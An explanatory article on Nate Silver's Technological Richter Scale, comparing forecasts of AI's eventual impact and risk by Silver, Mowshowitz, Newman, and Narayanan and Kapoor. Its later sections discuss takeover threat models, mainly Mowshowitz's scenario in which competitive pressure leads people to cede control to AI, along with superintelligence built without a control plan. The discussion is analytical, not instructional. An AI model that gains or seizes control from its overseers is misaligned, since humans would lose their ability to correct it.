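# Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale and the impact of AI

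## The scale and its ten levels

The Technological Richter Scale (TRS) ranks inventions by how much they affect society. It runs from 1, for a passing thought, to 10, for a technology that opens a new epoch for the planet. The American statistician and writer Nate Silver introduced it in his 2024 book *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything* to frame the debate about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. The name comes from the earthquake scale that the physicist Charles Richter devised in 1935.

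Silver is best known for forecasting elections. He was making a living from online poker when a 2006 US law cut off payments to poker sites. In a 2024 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players*, Conversations with Tyler), he said he turned to politics because he wanted the law's supporters to lose their seats in Congress. He founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, left it in 2023, and now writes the newsletter *Silver Bulletin*.

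*On the Edge* is about people who take calculated risks, including poker players, sports bettors, venture capitalists and cryptocurrency traders. Silver calls their shared culture "the River" and contrasts it with "the Village", his name for the more cautious world of government, media and academia. According to ABC News' *Nate Silver makes a compelling case for taking more risks*, his thesis is that people are generally too risk-averse, and that those who pick their gambles well often come out ahead.

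The River's basic tool is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), a blog post by a stock-market investor, retells an example from the 2016 presidential election. Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, while prediction markets were at about 17%. For anyone who trusted Silver's number, a contract that cost 17 cents and paid a dollar if Trump won was worth 29 cents, so it was a good bet even though it would lose about seven times in ten. Silver later uses the same reasoning to place nuclear weapons on his scale.

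The last part of the book is about AI, and the scale appears about four-fifths of the way through. By then Silver had talked to people with very different expectations, from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Arguments between such people tend to mix up how powerful AI will become with how dangerous a very powerful AI would be. Someone who pictures a better search engine and someone who pictures a machine that outthinks humanity can argue about danger for a long time before noticing they have different machines in mind. A list of familiar inventions gives them a way to settle first whether AI will be like the VCR, like electricity, or like nothing before it.

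Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, his response to *On the Edge*, thought the scale did this job better than other methods. In his view, it shows that many, perhaps most, disagreements about extinction risk from AI are disagreements about what AI will be able to do. Bayesian Investor took a similar view, writing that sceptics expect at most an 8 this century while worriers expect something closer to a 10. Both reviewers themselves expect AI to end up near the top of the scale, so this explanation of the disagreement comes from one side of it.

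### What Silver borrows from earthquakes

Silver applies two features of the earthquake scale to inventions. Mowshowitz quotes his account at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

The scale is logarithmic, so each level represents ten times the impact of the one below it. A level 8 invention has ten times the impact of a level 7 and a hundred times the impact of a level 6. Fractions of a level also multiply the impact. Half a level is a factor of about three (10 to the power 0.5 is roughly 3.2), and an invention at 6.8 has about six times the impact of one at 6.0. Small gaps near the top of the scale therefore represent very large differences in impact. A person who rates AI at 10 assigns it a hundred times the impact that a person who rates it at 8 does.

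The other feature is that earthquakes become about ten times less common with each magnitude. In a typical year there are more than a hundred of magnitude 6, around fifteen of magnitude 7 and about one of magnitude 8 or above. Silver supposes that inventions become rarer at a similar rate, and his descriptions of the upper levels follow this pattern. A 6 is a candidate for technology of the year, a 7 is among the leading inventions of the decade, and an 8 is a candidate for technology of the century. If the pattern continues, a 9 should appear about once in a thousand years and a 10 about once in ten thousand, though these rates are rough because each period can have several candidates.

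Taken literally, the two rules imply that all the 6s in history have had about as much total impact as all the 7s or all the 8s, because inventions at each level have ten times the impact of those one level down but are ten times rarer.

Silver makes a slip when he describes Richter's scale as a measure of energy and a magnitude 7 earthquake as ten times more powerful than a 6. The factor of ten applies to ground motion, the size of the swing that a seismograph records at a given distance. In the standard formula, the logarithm of the energy rises by 1.5 for each magnitude, so one step means 10 to the power 1.5, or about 32 times the energy, and two steps mean a thousand times.

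The slip doesn't affect the TRS itself, since Silver can choose his own factor and plainly means ten. But it would matter to anyone who took the comparison with energy seriously. With a factor of 32, a 10 would have a million times the impact of a 6, rather than ten thousand times, and the two rules would no longer cancel. A handful of the largest inventions would then account for most of the impact of technology, just as a handful of the largest earthquakes release most of the energy from earthquakes.

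### The levels in order

Silver describes the lower levels briefly and goes into more detail from level 6 onward, where he starts to rank inventions within a level as well as between levels.

| Level | What belongs there | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea that never fully forms | A thought in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone acts on but does not spread | A slightly better chicken brine, known to one family |
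| 3 | An idea that enters some official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A first commercial sale, or a sale of the rights |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters within its category | Cool Ranch Doritos; the leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | An invention that disrupts its own field and has some effects outside it | Post-it notes (6.0); the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
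| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7); social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, with disruption throughout society | Cars; electricity; the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire; the wheel; agriculture; the printing press; nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A technology that opens a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet | AI taking humanity's dominant position; other forms of technological singularity |

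The first five levels follow an invention from idea to commercial sale. A patent filing or a prototype is enough to move it from 2 to 3, and a paying customer moves it from 3 to 4. These levels describe stages of development more than quantities, and it is hard to see a tenfold increase in impact from one to the next. Even the Post-it note is in the upper half of the scale. Mowshowitz raised the possibility of compressing the lower levels to make room at the top, which would remove little of use to the AI debate, since hardly anyone in it argues that AI is only a 3.

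From level 6 up, the test changes to how far a technology's effects spread. The Post-it note is clever and useful enough to reach the bottom of level 6. The VCR changed people's evenings at home and then the film business, so Silver puts it near the top of the level, with six to eight times the impact of the Post-it note if the tenfold rule holds. At level 7 the effects reach most people's daily lives, at 8 they run through the whole of society, and at 9 they change the course of history permanently. Silver reckons there have been about ten level 9 technologies at most.

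Silver gives no formula for his placements, so each one is a judgment. Mowshowitz objects to rating the blockchain a 7 and thinks Silver underrates credit cards.

### Nuclear weapons and the Holocene

Silver calls nuclear weapons an odd case among the 9s. Fire and agriculture remade daily life for nearly everyone who came after them, but nuclear weapons have had no such obvious effect on people who live in a superpower protected by its own arsenal, though Silver adds that someone in Ukraine might feel differently. He justifies the 9 by expected value. Nuclear weapons were the first invention that could destroy humanity, and even a modest probability of that outcome matters a great deal.

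Because each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, a one-in-ten chance of a level 10 event has the same expected impact as a certain level 9 event, and a one-in-a-hundred chance has the same expected impact as a certain level 8 event. Silver gives no probability for nuclear war at this point, so his 9 for nuclear weapons is a rough judgment based on expected value. That rating rests largely on what people might yet do with the weapons, whereas he rates printing a 9 for what people have done with it over more than five centuries. The precedent of counting possible future effects matters a good deal for AI, because most of its effects lie in the future.

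A 10 is even harder to assess because Silver lists no past invention at that level. He defines it as a technology that would bring about a change on the scale of the start of the Holocene, the present geological epoch, which began roughly twelve thousand years ago. Silver describes the Holocene as the period in which humans became the dominant species and began to reshape the Earth with their technologies. AI that displaced humans from that dominant position would qualify.

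Geologists date the start of the Holocene by the warming at the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, rather than by human dominance. Silver's version is better read as describing the size of a 10, which is large enough that a geologist of the far future would need a new name for what followed. It is still somewhat unclear what the earlier 10 was. Agriculture began around the start of the Holocene, and Silver rates it a 9, so human dominance seems to be the joint product of many inventions, none of which reaches 10 alone. In Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay that borrows the scale, the only earlier 10 is the emergence of humans. Silver expressly sets aside the origin of *Homo sapiens* in favour of the later moment when the species came to dominate. On either reading, a 10 has happened at most once in the human past, and it was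 not the work of one inventor or machine.

### Size of impact and the terms of the AI debate

The scale measures how much change a technology causes, regardless of whether the change is good. Nuclear weapons share a level with the printing press. A high 7 for social media doesn't depend on whether it has made people happier or miserable. A world in which AI cures every disease and one in which AI has wiped out humanity would both score 10. Silver deals with good and bad outcomes separately, in a chart of possible futures for AI at each of the upper levels.

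Four terms often come up in arguments about the top of the scale. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People set the threshold differently, and one working definition, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the subject, which describes a machine that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates one version of the gap between AGI and superintelligence, the time from AGI to an AI that could pack a century of technological progress into one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. The post gives a 25% chance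 that this gap will be under two years, 50% that it will be under ten, and 75% under fifty.

A *technological singularity* is a hypothesized burst of technological progress too fast for people to follow or predict. Silver credits the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil with popularizing the phrase. The EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* describes a narrower idea, in which an AI rapidly reaches superhuman ability by improving itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. Silver counts any form of singularity as a 10, even one in which AI does not take control from humans.

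The last term, *p(doom)*, is a person's probability that AI will destroy civilization or leave it in a permanently terrible state. Some people count only human extinction, while others also include a future in which humans survive but have lost all say over what happens.

This number combines the two questions that Silver's scale separates. Suppose two people agree that a level 10 AI would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that anything less would have none. If one thinks AI has a 4% chance of reaching level 10 and the other thinks it has an 80% chance, their p(doom) figures will be 2% and 40%. If they compare only those figures, they will seem to disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, when they disagree only about how likely anyone is to build it.

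## Silver's estimates for AI, 2024 to 2026

In *On the Edge*, Silver uses a chart to combine the level AI might reach with how good or bad the result would be, rather than giving AI a single placement. The levels run up the chart and the outcomes run across it, with extraordinarily good outcomes at the far left and bad ones to the right. A line marks the threshold that Silver thought AI had already passed. Mowshowitz reproduces the chart and comments on each level.

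That line was probably just below level 7. Mowshowitz wanted to move it up, though he conceded that AI had not yet had as much impact as the inventions at level 7, and he thought Silver was leaving 7 open as a final result. If the line was just below 7, Silver thought that AI in 2024 had had roughly the impact of the VCR, and that its eventual impact could be anything from that of credit cards to that of a new geological epoch.

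Silver splits the outcomes at level 10 evenly between very good and very bad. A machine that takes over humanity's dominant position would leave little room for a mild result, whereas social media can be somewhat good or somewhat bad for people. Silver also allows for bad outcomes at the lower levels, and at level 8 he allows for more of them than Mowshowitz thinks reasonable.

The even split applies only if AI reaches level 10, so it is not itself a p(doom). Silver gave his p(doom) a few months after the book came out.

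### What a p(doom) of 5 to 10% implies

In a January 2025 post on *Silver Bulletin*, Silver wrote that even a bearish case for AI was "a high 7 or low 8", which is somewhere between social media and the internet. This is higher than the line on his chart, but the line marks the impact AI had already had, while the bearish case is his estimate of its eventual impact if progress disappointed.

He also described an outcome between a fizzle and a singularity, comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and thought it might be the default. That would be around a 9 on the scale, since it is bigger than the internet but smaller than a new epoch. He put his p(doom), or estimated risk of catastrophe, in line with what he took to be an expert consensus of 5 to 10%.

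Together with the even split in the book, this figure limits how likely Silver can think a level 10 is. Total p(doom) has two parts:

p(doom) = P(level 10) × P(doom if level 10) + P(below 10) × P(doom if below 10)

If half of all level 10 outcomes are doom and nothing below 10 can cause it, a p(doom) of 5 to 10% implies that the chance of a 10 is twice that, or 10 to 20%. This range is a cap, because any risk from lower levels would reduce it. For example, if AI had a 40% chance of ending up at 9 and a 5% chance of causing doom from there, level 9 would account for two percentage points of p(doom). Level 10 would then account for the remaining three to eight points, and its probability would fall to between 6 and 16%.

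The assumption that every bad outcome at level 10 counts as doom is questionable. Silver's chart sorts outcomes into good and bad, and a very bad future could still leave civilization neither destroyed nor permanently ruined. If only half of the bad outcomes counted as doom, a quarter of all 10s would end in doom and the cap would double.

| Share of level 10 outcomes that end in doom | Highest chance of a 10 if p(doom) is 5% | Highest chance of a 10 if p(doom) is 10% |
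|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 75% | 7% | 13% |

On the straightforward reading, Silver gave at least an 80% chance in January 2025 that AI would rank below level 10. This fits his remark that something like the Industrial Revolution may be the default, so the post is compatible with the even split in the book.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a 10 to 20% chance of a 10 has the same expected impact as a guaranteed 9.0 to 9.3, even before counting the other outcomes. Silver applied the same expected-value reasoning to nuclear weapons. He could think that AI will most likely finish below 10 and still rank its expected impact with that of fire and the printing press.

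### Doubts about superintelligence

Silver had become more sceptical about the top of the scale before the book was published. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler recorded on 22 July 2024, he said that in the six months since the text went to the printer he had become a little less convinced that superintelligence was inevitable. He found it plausible that AI would level off at the ability of a very smart human generalist, with greater strength in some areas. He also suggested that people might learn more from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about the mathematical structure of language than about machine intelligence.

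A year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies* (2025), he put AI at about the 40th percentile of the progress he had expected, slightly below the middle of his range. That same month, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Cowen had said they might.

Silver was wary of reading much into the medal. AI companies had targeted the Olympiad for its prestige, he said, so there was some teaching to the test. He distinguished static problems, such as those in mathematics, from dynamic ones, in which the inputs keep changing and other people react to what you do. His example of a dynamic problem was poker, which specialised programs called solvers play extremely well but the language models of mid-2025 played very badly. They had learned from mediocre written discussion of poker hands and couldn't work out the underlying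 strategy from it.

He also objected that people move too quickly from one kind of AI to the next. He considered an AI that can do most desk jobs to a rough standard a long way from one that can do physical work, and both a long way from superintelligence. He was not persuaded that there would be an intelligence explosion, and doubted that he ever had been. He noted that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, came from forecasters who had since lengthened their own timelines by a couple of years.

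Yet his p(doom) had risen since the book. He told Cowen that he had said so in a new preface for the paperback, which he wrote in February and March 2025. The reasons he gave were mostly political. Elon Musk had great influence in the White House at the time, the government was pushing to speed up AI development, and new tariffs were coming into force. He wrote the preface only a month or two after the post with the 5 to 10% figure, so that figure may already include some or all of the increase.

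Cowen found it odd that Silver seemed to believe AI could not match a good forecaster but could kill everyone. Silver answered that he worried about people using AI to kill other people, since it could help them produce weapons or dangerous chemicals or carry out terrorism. Cowen replied that those would be bad events but not doom. Silver then raised the possibility that someone will eventually invent a technology that lets any one unstable person destroy the world. He did count it in AI's favour that the systems had turned out more human-like than people expected.

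Silver's answer is sound, because misuse of this kind doesn't require a superintelligence, but it complicates the cap. If levels describe how capable AI is, a level 9 AI could cause a catastrophe, and the chance of a 10 has to be lower than the simple division gives. If levels describe AI's effects on the world, any AI that wiped out humanity would be a 10 by definition, however limited its abilities, and the cap still applies. Silver's definitions refer to effects, which favours the second reading.

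### Explicit odds

In ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, another interview from 2025, Silver gave a 25% chance that AI "just blows our socks off" on a fairly short timeline, and another 25% that it does so over one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50% to AI being more important than the internet or the car without fundamentally changing how people deal with one another.

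Even the least dramatic of these is at the upper end of level 8 or beyond, because the internet and the car are two of Silver's standard examples of an 8. The estimates include no separate share for AI fizzling out.

The half in which AI blows our socks off is harder to place on the scale because Silver attached no levels to it. If all of it were level 10, an even split would imply a p(doom) of at least 25%, far above the January figure. To keep p(doom) at 5 to 10%, only 10 to 20 of those 50 percentage points could be level 10, and the other 30 to 40 would have to be around level 9. He may also have had a shorter period in mind when he gave his p(doom). The near-term 25% alone would produce 12.5%, not far above the 5 to 10% range. These were rough numbers from a conversation and shouldn't be relied on too heavily, but they suggest that he thought very large effects were about as likely as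 not.

Silver explained the more modest half with an argument about politics. An AI can learn which fundraising email gets the most replies, but once people have seen the same kind of email fifty or a hundred times, they start to ignore or resent it, so the advantage disappears as others adapt. He expected politics and international relations to be among the areas most resistant to AI, for much the same reason he thought poker was hard for language models. He also applied this reasoning to forecasting, where events have since tested it.

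### The superforecaster prediction

In the 2024 interview for Conversations with Tyler, Cowen first asked when an AI could interview Silver for half an hour and then forecast the next presidential election better than he could. Silver thought elections would be one of the safer areas for human forecasters because the data are sparse, the mathematics is fairly complex and forecasting them often requires judgment.

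Cowen then set a lower bar, asking when an AI would be as good as one of the "superforecasters" identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that some people predict world events much more accurately than others, year after year. Cowen guessed three to four years, "closer to three, maybe even two", while Silver guessed 15 or 20. Silver said that prediction was a hard skill that probably benefits from life experience, and that unstructured problems were difficult for AI.

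Silver and Cowen returned to the bet in July 2025 in Conversations with Tyler. Cowen misremembered Silver's figure as at least 10 to 15 years, and Silver said that was probably about right. Cowen's own estimate was now one to two years. He didn't think it required superintelligence, because superforecasters are disciplined and have good methods but are not Einsteins.

Cowen was right. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. Metaculus separately compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a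 statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concluded in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He cited the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasts. So AI took a little over two years to reach parity, which is at the short end of Cowen's range. Silver's lower figure was about seven times as long as it actually took.

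Some points count in Silver's favour. The top systems are usually specialised, using software built around a general model to help it research and weigh evidence. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. But Cowen had asked about AI in general, and Silver expected developers to stack models on top of one another. It is also still unclear how well AI does on less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the odds of another. And the Metaculus results don't show whether AI can beat Silver at forecasting elections, which was Cowen's first question.

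The 20-point gap in spring 2025 is a better defence. When Silver stood by his forecast that July, people were well ahead, and his description of the models he was using may have been fair. But he underestimated how quickly they would improve. Alexander writes that hardly anyone had thought such a complete solution possible even a year before.

Matching superforecasters does not move AI up a level on the scale, because levels depend on effects and good forecasts have to change something first. But the reasoning behind Silver's miss was also partly why he doubted superintelligence. He thought messy, changing problems would hold AI back. Forecasting world events is such a problem, and it held AI back for about two years. His argument may still be right about negotiation or running a country, but it is less convincing than it was in 2025.

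### Silver's warnings in 2026

In early 2026 Silver published a *Silver Bulletin* post rejecting the idea of a "gentle" singularity. Sam Altman had used the phrase as the title of a 2025 essay arguing that enormous change would arrive gradually enough for people to get used to it. Silver's disagreement is consistent with his chart, which shows almost no outcomes between very good and very bad at level 10. However, a gentle transition is not the same as a good outcome, since a violent upheaval could in principle end well.

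Silver's tone was much sharper by the autumn. When he introduced his post *AI is moving way too fast* on 24 November, he warned readers that it was blunt (Silver, 2026). In the passage he quoted, he called the situation "increasingly unhinged". He thought it insane that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were "racing toward recursive superintelligence" without a confident plan to control it, let alone to align it with wider human interests. Recursive superintelligence would result from an intelligence explosion, which he had doubted sixteen months earlier.

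The passage doesn't give a probability or a level on the scale. Silver may now think a 10 is much more likely, but his warning doesn't depend on that. Someone who gives a level 10 only a 10% chance, and expects half of such outcomes to be catastrophic, already accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is reason enough to be appalled at companies trying to reach that level without a plan.

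## Views that AI will score higher or lower

Silver thinks AI could score anywhere from a high 7 to a 10. Zvi Mowshowitz expects a 10 unless progress stops. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, sees a strong case for a 10 within fifty years but doubts that AI will transform the world in the next few. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which Silver rates as 8s.

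### Forecasts from 8 to 10

In September 2024 Mowshowitz argued that AI was already assured of an 8. In the sceptics' scenario, where AI proves to be "only internet big", models improve by about one more generation, to what he called GPT-5 level, and then stall. He thought people would still spend years putting these models to use, while costs fell at least tenfold and developers built better software around them. He rated the result at about 8.5. His Twitter followers were less sure, with only 45% agreeing that GPT-5-level models would be at least as big as the internet.

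He thought any substantial advance beyond that generation would take AI into the 9s, and probably on to superintelligence. He counts superintelligence as a 10 even if humans stay in control and everything goes well, because creating something smarter than people changes more than agriculture or fire did.

Mowshowitz is more optimistic than Silver about the lower levels of the chart of outcomes and more pessimistic about the top. If AI stopped at 7, he would be at least 90% confident of a substantially good result. At 8, he puts the chance of an extraordinarily good result at 70% or more, and his only worry is that AI might enable some highly disruptive technology that nobody can defend against. At 10, he thinks the odds are against humanity.

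Newman's essay on Second Thoughts uses the phrase "Richter 10.0 AI" for what would bring about an "Unrecognizable Age". It requires three things:

- AI that can do almost anything people can do, at least as fast and as well, including work that calls for judgment and taste
- robots that come close to the same standard in physical work
- advances in materials and manufacturing that let people build far more while doing less damage to the environment

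Newman doesn't argue for each requirement separately, but his reasons are fairly clear from the limits he expects to disappear. Past inventions suited only some uses, so people who lost their jobs moved to work that no machine could do yet. AI that learns new jobs faster than people can would take that new work too, but without robots it could take only desk work. People would still have to build the factories and run the laboratory experiments, and the supply of workers grows slowly. Capable robots could do this physical work, and factories could make more of them. Output would then depend on what the robots could build and where they could find materials, which is why better manufacturing and resources from beyond Earth matter.

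Newman sets a higher bar for a 10 than Mowshowitz, who would give that score to a superintelligence that ran only in data centres, with no robots to carry out its plans. Newman would count such a system as only one of the things a 10 requires.

Newman expects AI to become more adaptable than people within decades. He compares 1975, when the most advanced AI included rule-based systems that showed promise in medical diagnosis but never saw real use, with 2025, when AI was beating elite humans in mathematics and coding competitions. He thinks another fifty years of such progress would almost certainly produce extraordinary AI. His other evidence, two thousand years of accelerating economic growth, is weaker. A reader of the essay replied that world output since 1950 follows a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means steady percentage growth rather than acceleration. The same reader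 doubted that AI was becoming more adaptable, because when a model fails at a task, its user can rarely retrain it and usually has to wait for a better model.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by Narayanan and Kapoor through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, gives the lowest of the three forecasts. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades.

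Narayanan and Kapoor do not use Silver's scale, so placing them near 8 is an inference from their comparison of AI with electricity and the internet. That score may be too low, because in his July 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", which would be closer to a 9. He and Kapoor describe their forecast as a median outcome and say they do not know what will come after it, so their expectation of roughly an 8 or a 9 applies only to the foreseeable future.

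In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people in August 2025, and some of them took a new interest in the pair's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change whether people agree with them.

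### Whether AI is already an 8

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effects on society. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, where AI is especially strong.

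In *AI 157 Burn the Boats* (February 2026), Mowshowitz reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that the figure was very noisy. He thought it mostly invalidated forecasts such as that of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026. Her forecast now looks close, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues criticised the announcement because the supposedly single prompt ran to thousands of lines and Google had not released the code. But they wrote that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

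The number of people who use AI, now more than a billion, is a poor measure of its impact. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that access to the technology is not the same as use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using its slower "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models came out. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now old, and GPT-5 has since greatly increased the use of thinking models by switching to them automatically.

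The labour market is a better test. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson concluded that AI's economic effects so far were those of a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan list his evidence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

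National averages can hide losses among particular groups. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear drop in total employment. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something other than AI is at least partly responsible (reported by Head Topics, November 2026).

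By Silver's definitions, AI's impact so far is in the 7s, probably near the top. It has had a measurable effect on everyday life, which is the test for a 7. An 8 requires broad disruption throughout society, and a gap in employment for one age group in some occupations is not that broad. This rating is compatible with Mowshowitz's claim that an 8 was assured, because he was predicting the eventual effects of existing AI. Anyone who counts expected future effects, as Silver does for nuclear weapons, can already rate AI an 8 or higher.

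### Stopping at 9

Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at 9. He thinks an AI that mattered as much as agriculture or the printing press would probably already be superintelligent or able to help people build a superintelligence.

*The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same argument to animal-welfare campaigners, some of whom are planning for a future with both transformative AI and factory farms. According to the post, that future is implausible because either AI progress will slow, due to a natural obstacle or a deliberate choice, or superintelligence will make the world too strange for present plans to apply.

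Narayanan and Kapoor question whether greater ability leads so directly to greater impact. They divide the path into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use them, and organisations change their procedures and legal obligations to suit. Each stage has its own speed limit. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

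The later stages also hold back the earlier ones. In *Lab vs. Life*, Newman compares this view with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers need feedback from real use before they can make the next advance. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and agents that book travel. Such systems must learn from real failures, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

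This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an AI that improves its own design to become superintelligent. They think it could find a better training method but could not get around the external obstacles to building and using powerful AI. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar point about the economy, listing court cases, compliance rules, old computer systems and political opposition as obstacles. It criticizes people who dismiss these with a vague reference to "competitive pressures".

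This argument is weakest when applied to AI research. An AI company can have its own models do its research without a regulator's permission or any change in customers' habits. Narayanan acknowledged in his July 2026 talk that software engineers and AI researchers were having to adapt before other professions. If AI spreads fastest through the work that produces better AI, it could become far more capable while hospitals and law firms are still deciding how to use the previous version. Whether that leads to superintelligence depends on how much the research relies on experience from outside the laboratory. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, disputes both the speed limits on progress and the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

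Newman agrees that regulation and politics will slow AI down, but only for a while. He imagines that in 2055 a company or country lands ten thousand robots on the asteroid Ceres, where they need no permits and take nobody's job. The robots mine, manufacture and double their number every year, reaching about 10 million by 2065. Better materials and fusion power then cut the doubling time to six months, bringing the total to about ten trillion by 2075. An equal number of digital minds do research in data centres there, which Newman estimates is a million times the human effort.

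The arithmetic is correct, but the robots would have to find and correct their own mistakes without the years of human feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor think necessary. The story also begins after thirty more years of progress on Earth, where the usual obstacles apply. Newman could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about most of the next three decades and still expect a 10 in the second half of the century.

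Slow diffusion delays a 10 but doesn't rule one out. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's eventual impact is limited also depends on their claim that there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does at chess. They proposed forecasting as a test and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools. They think such teams already extract nearly all the available information, and what remains is unpredictable. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit.

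The bots tied with a team of professional forecasters in the summer of 2026, which is consistent with both positions. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if AI stays at parity. But the professionals had a large lead a year earlier, and if the bots keep improving at a similar rate, they will soon be clearly ahead.

### The odds at 10

Mowshowitz expects a bad outcome at 10 mainly because he thinks competition would push people to give up control to AI. He thinks this would happen even if developers learn to make AI that does what its user wants, which he does not take for granted. A firm whose managers check every decision would lose business to a rival that lets its AI decide, and armies and governments would face the same pressure. People would hand over more and more decisions, and those who used the most ruthless AIs would do best. Humans would end up with little control and no way to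 earn a living in competition with machines, and he doubts that many would survive for long. Avoiding this would require an agreement that keeps humans in charge even though they are less competitive, which he thinks would be very hard to achieve. He allows for a real chance that he is wrong about something important.

The best reply is that the pressure exists but need not lead to the predicted outcome. Competition takes place under rules, and AI would also help the people who make and enforce them. Regulators could use it to foresee the effects of handing over control, and rival countries could use it to negotiate agreements and check that everyone kept them. Someone who reasoned only from competition in 1830 might have predicted that factory wages would never rise. AI systems might also care about people, and even a little concern could be enough if keeping humanity comfortable took only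 a tiny share of their resources.

Mowshowitz includes both ideas in a list of arguments for optimism, which he orders roughly by plausibility. Better coordination comes sixth, and he thinks the arguments after it are much worse. The idea that treating humans well would take few resources comes tenth.

The coordination reply depends largely on timing. Governments would have to act while they still had the power, and they too would be under pressure to delegate decisions to AI. They may have decades to set the rules if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but almost no time if a laboratory produces superintelligence within a few years. The reply gives good reason to doubt that competition must end in disaster, but it doesn't show that the chance of avoiding disaster is at least even.

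Slow adoption gives less protection against deliberate misuse. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can do harm with AI before organisations adopt it. The two researchers would rely on stronger defences, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This risk exists well below level 10 and is close to the one exception Mowshowitz made to his optimism about a level 8.

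Mowshowitz wrote that when people say AI will be fine, they are mostly arguing that it will not be a 10, and most never address how a 10 would turn out. He collected more than thirty such arguments and took a few seriously, including the possibility that AI was near the top of an S-curve, where progress flattens out. He dismissed the idea that something much smarter than people would make little difference. He wanted sceptics to say openly that they expected about an 8 and would be very worried by a 9 or more.

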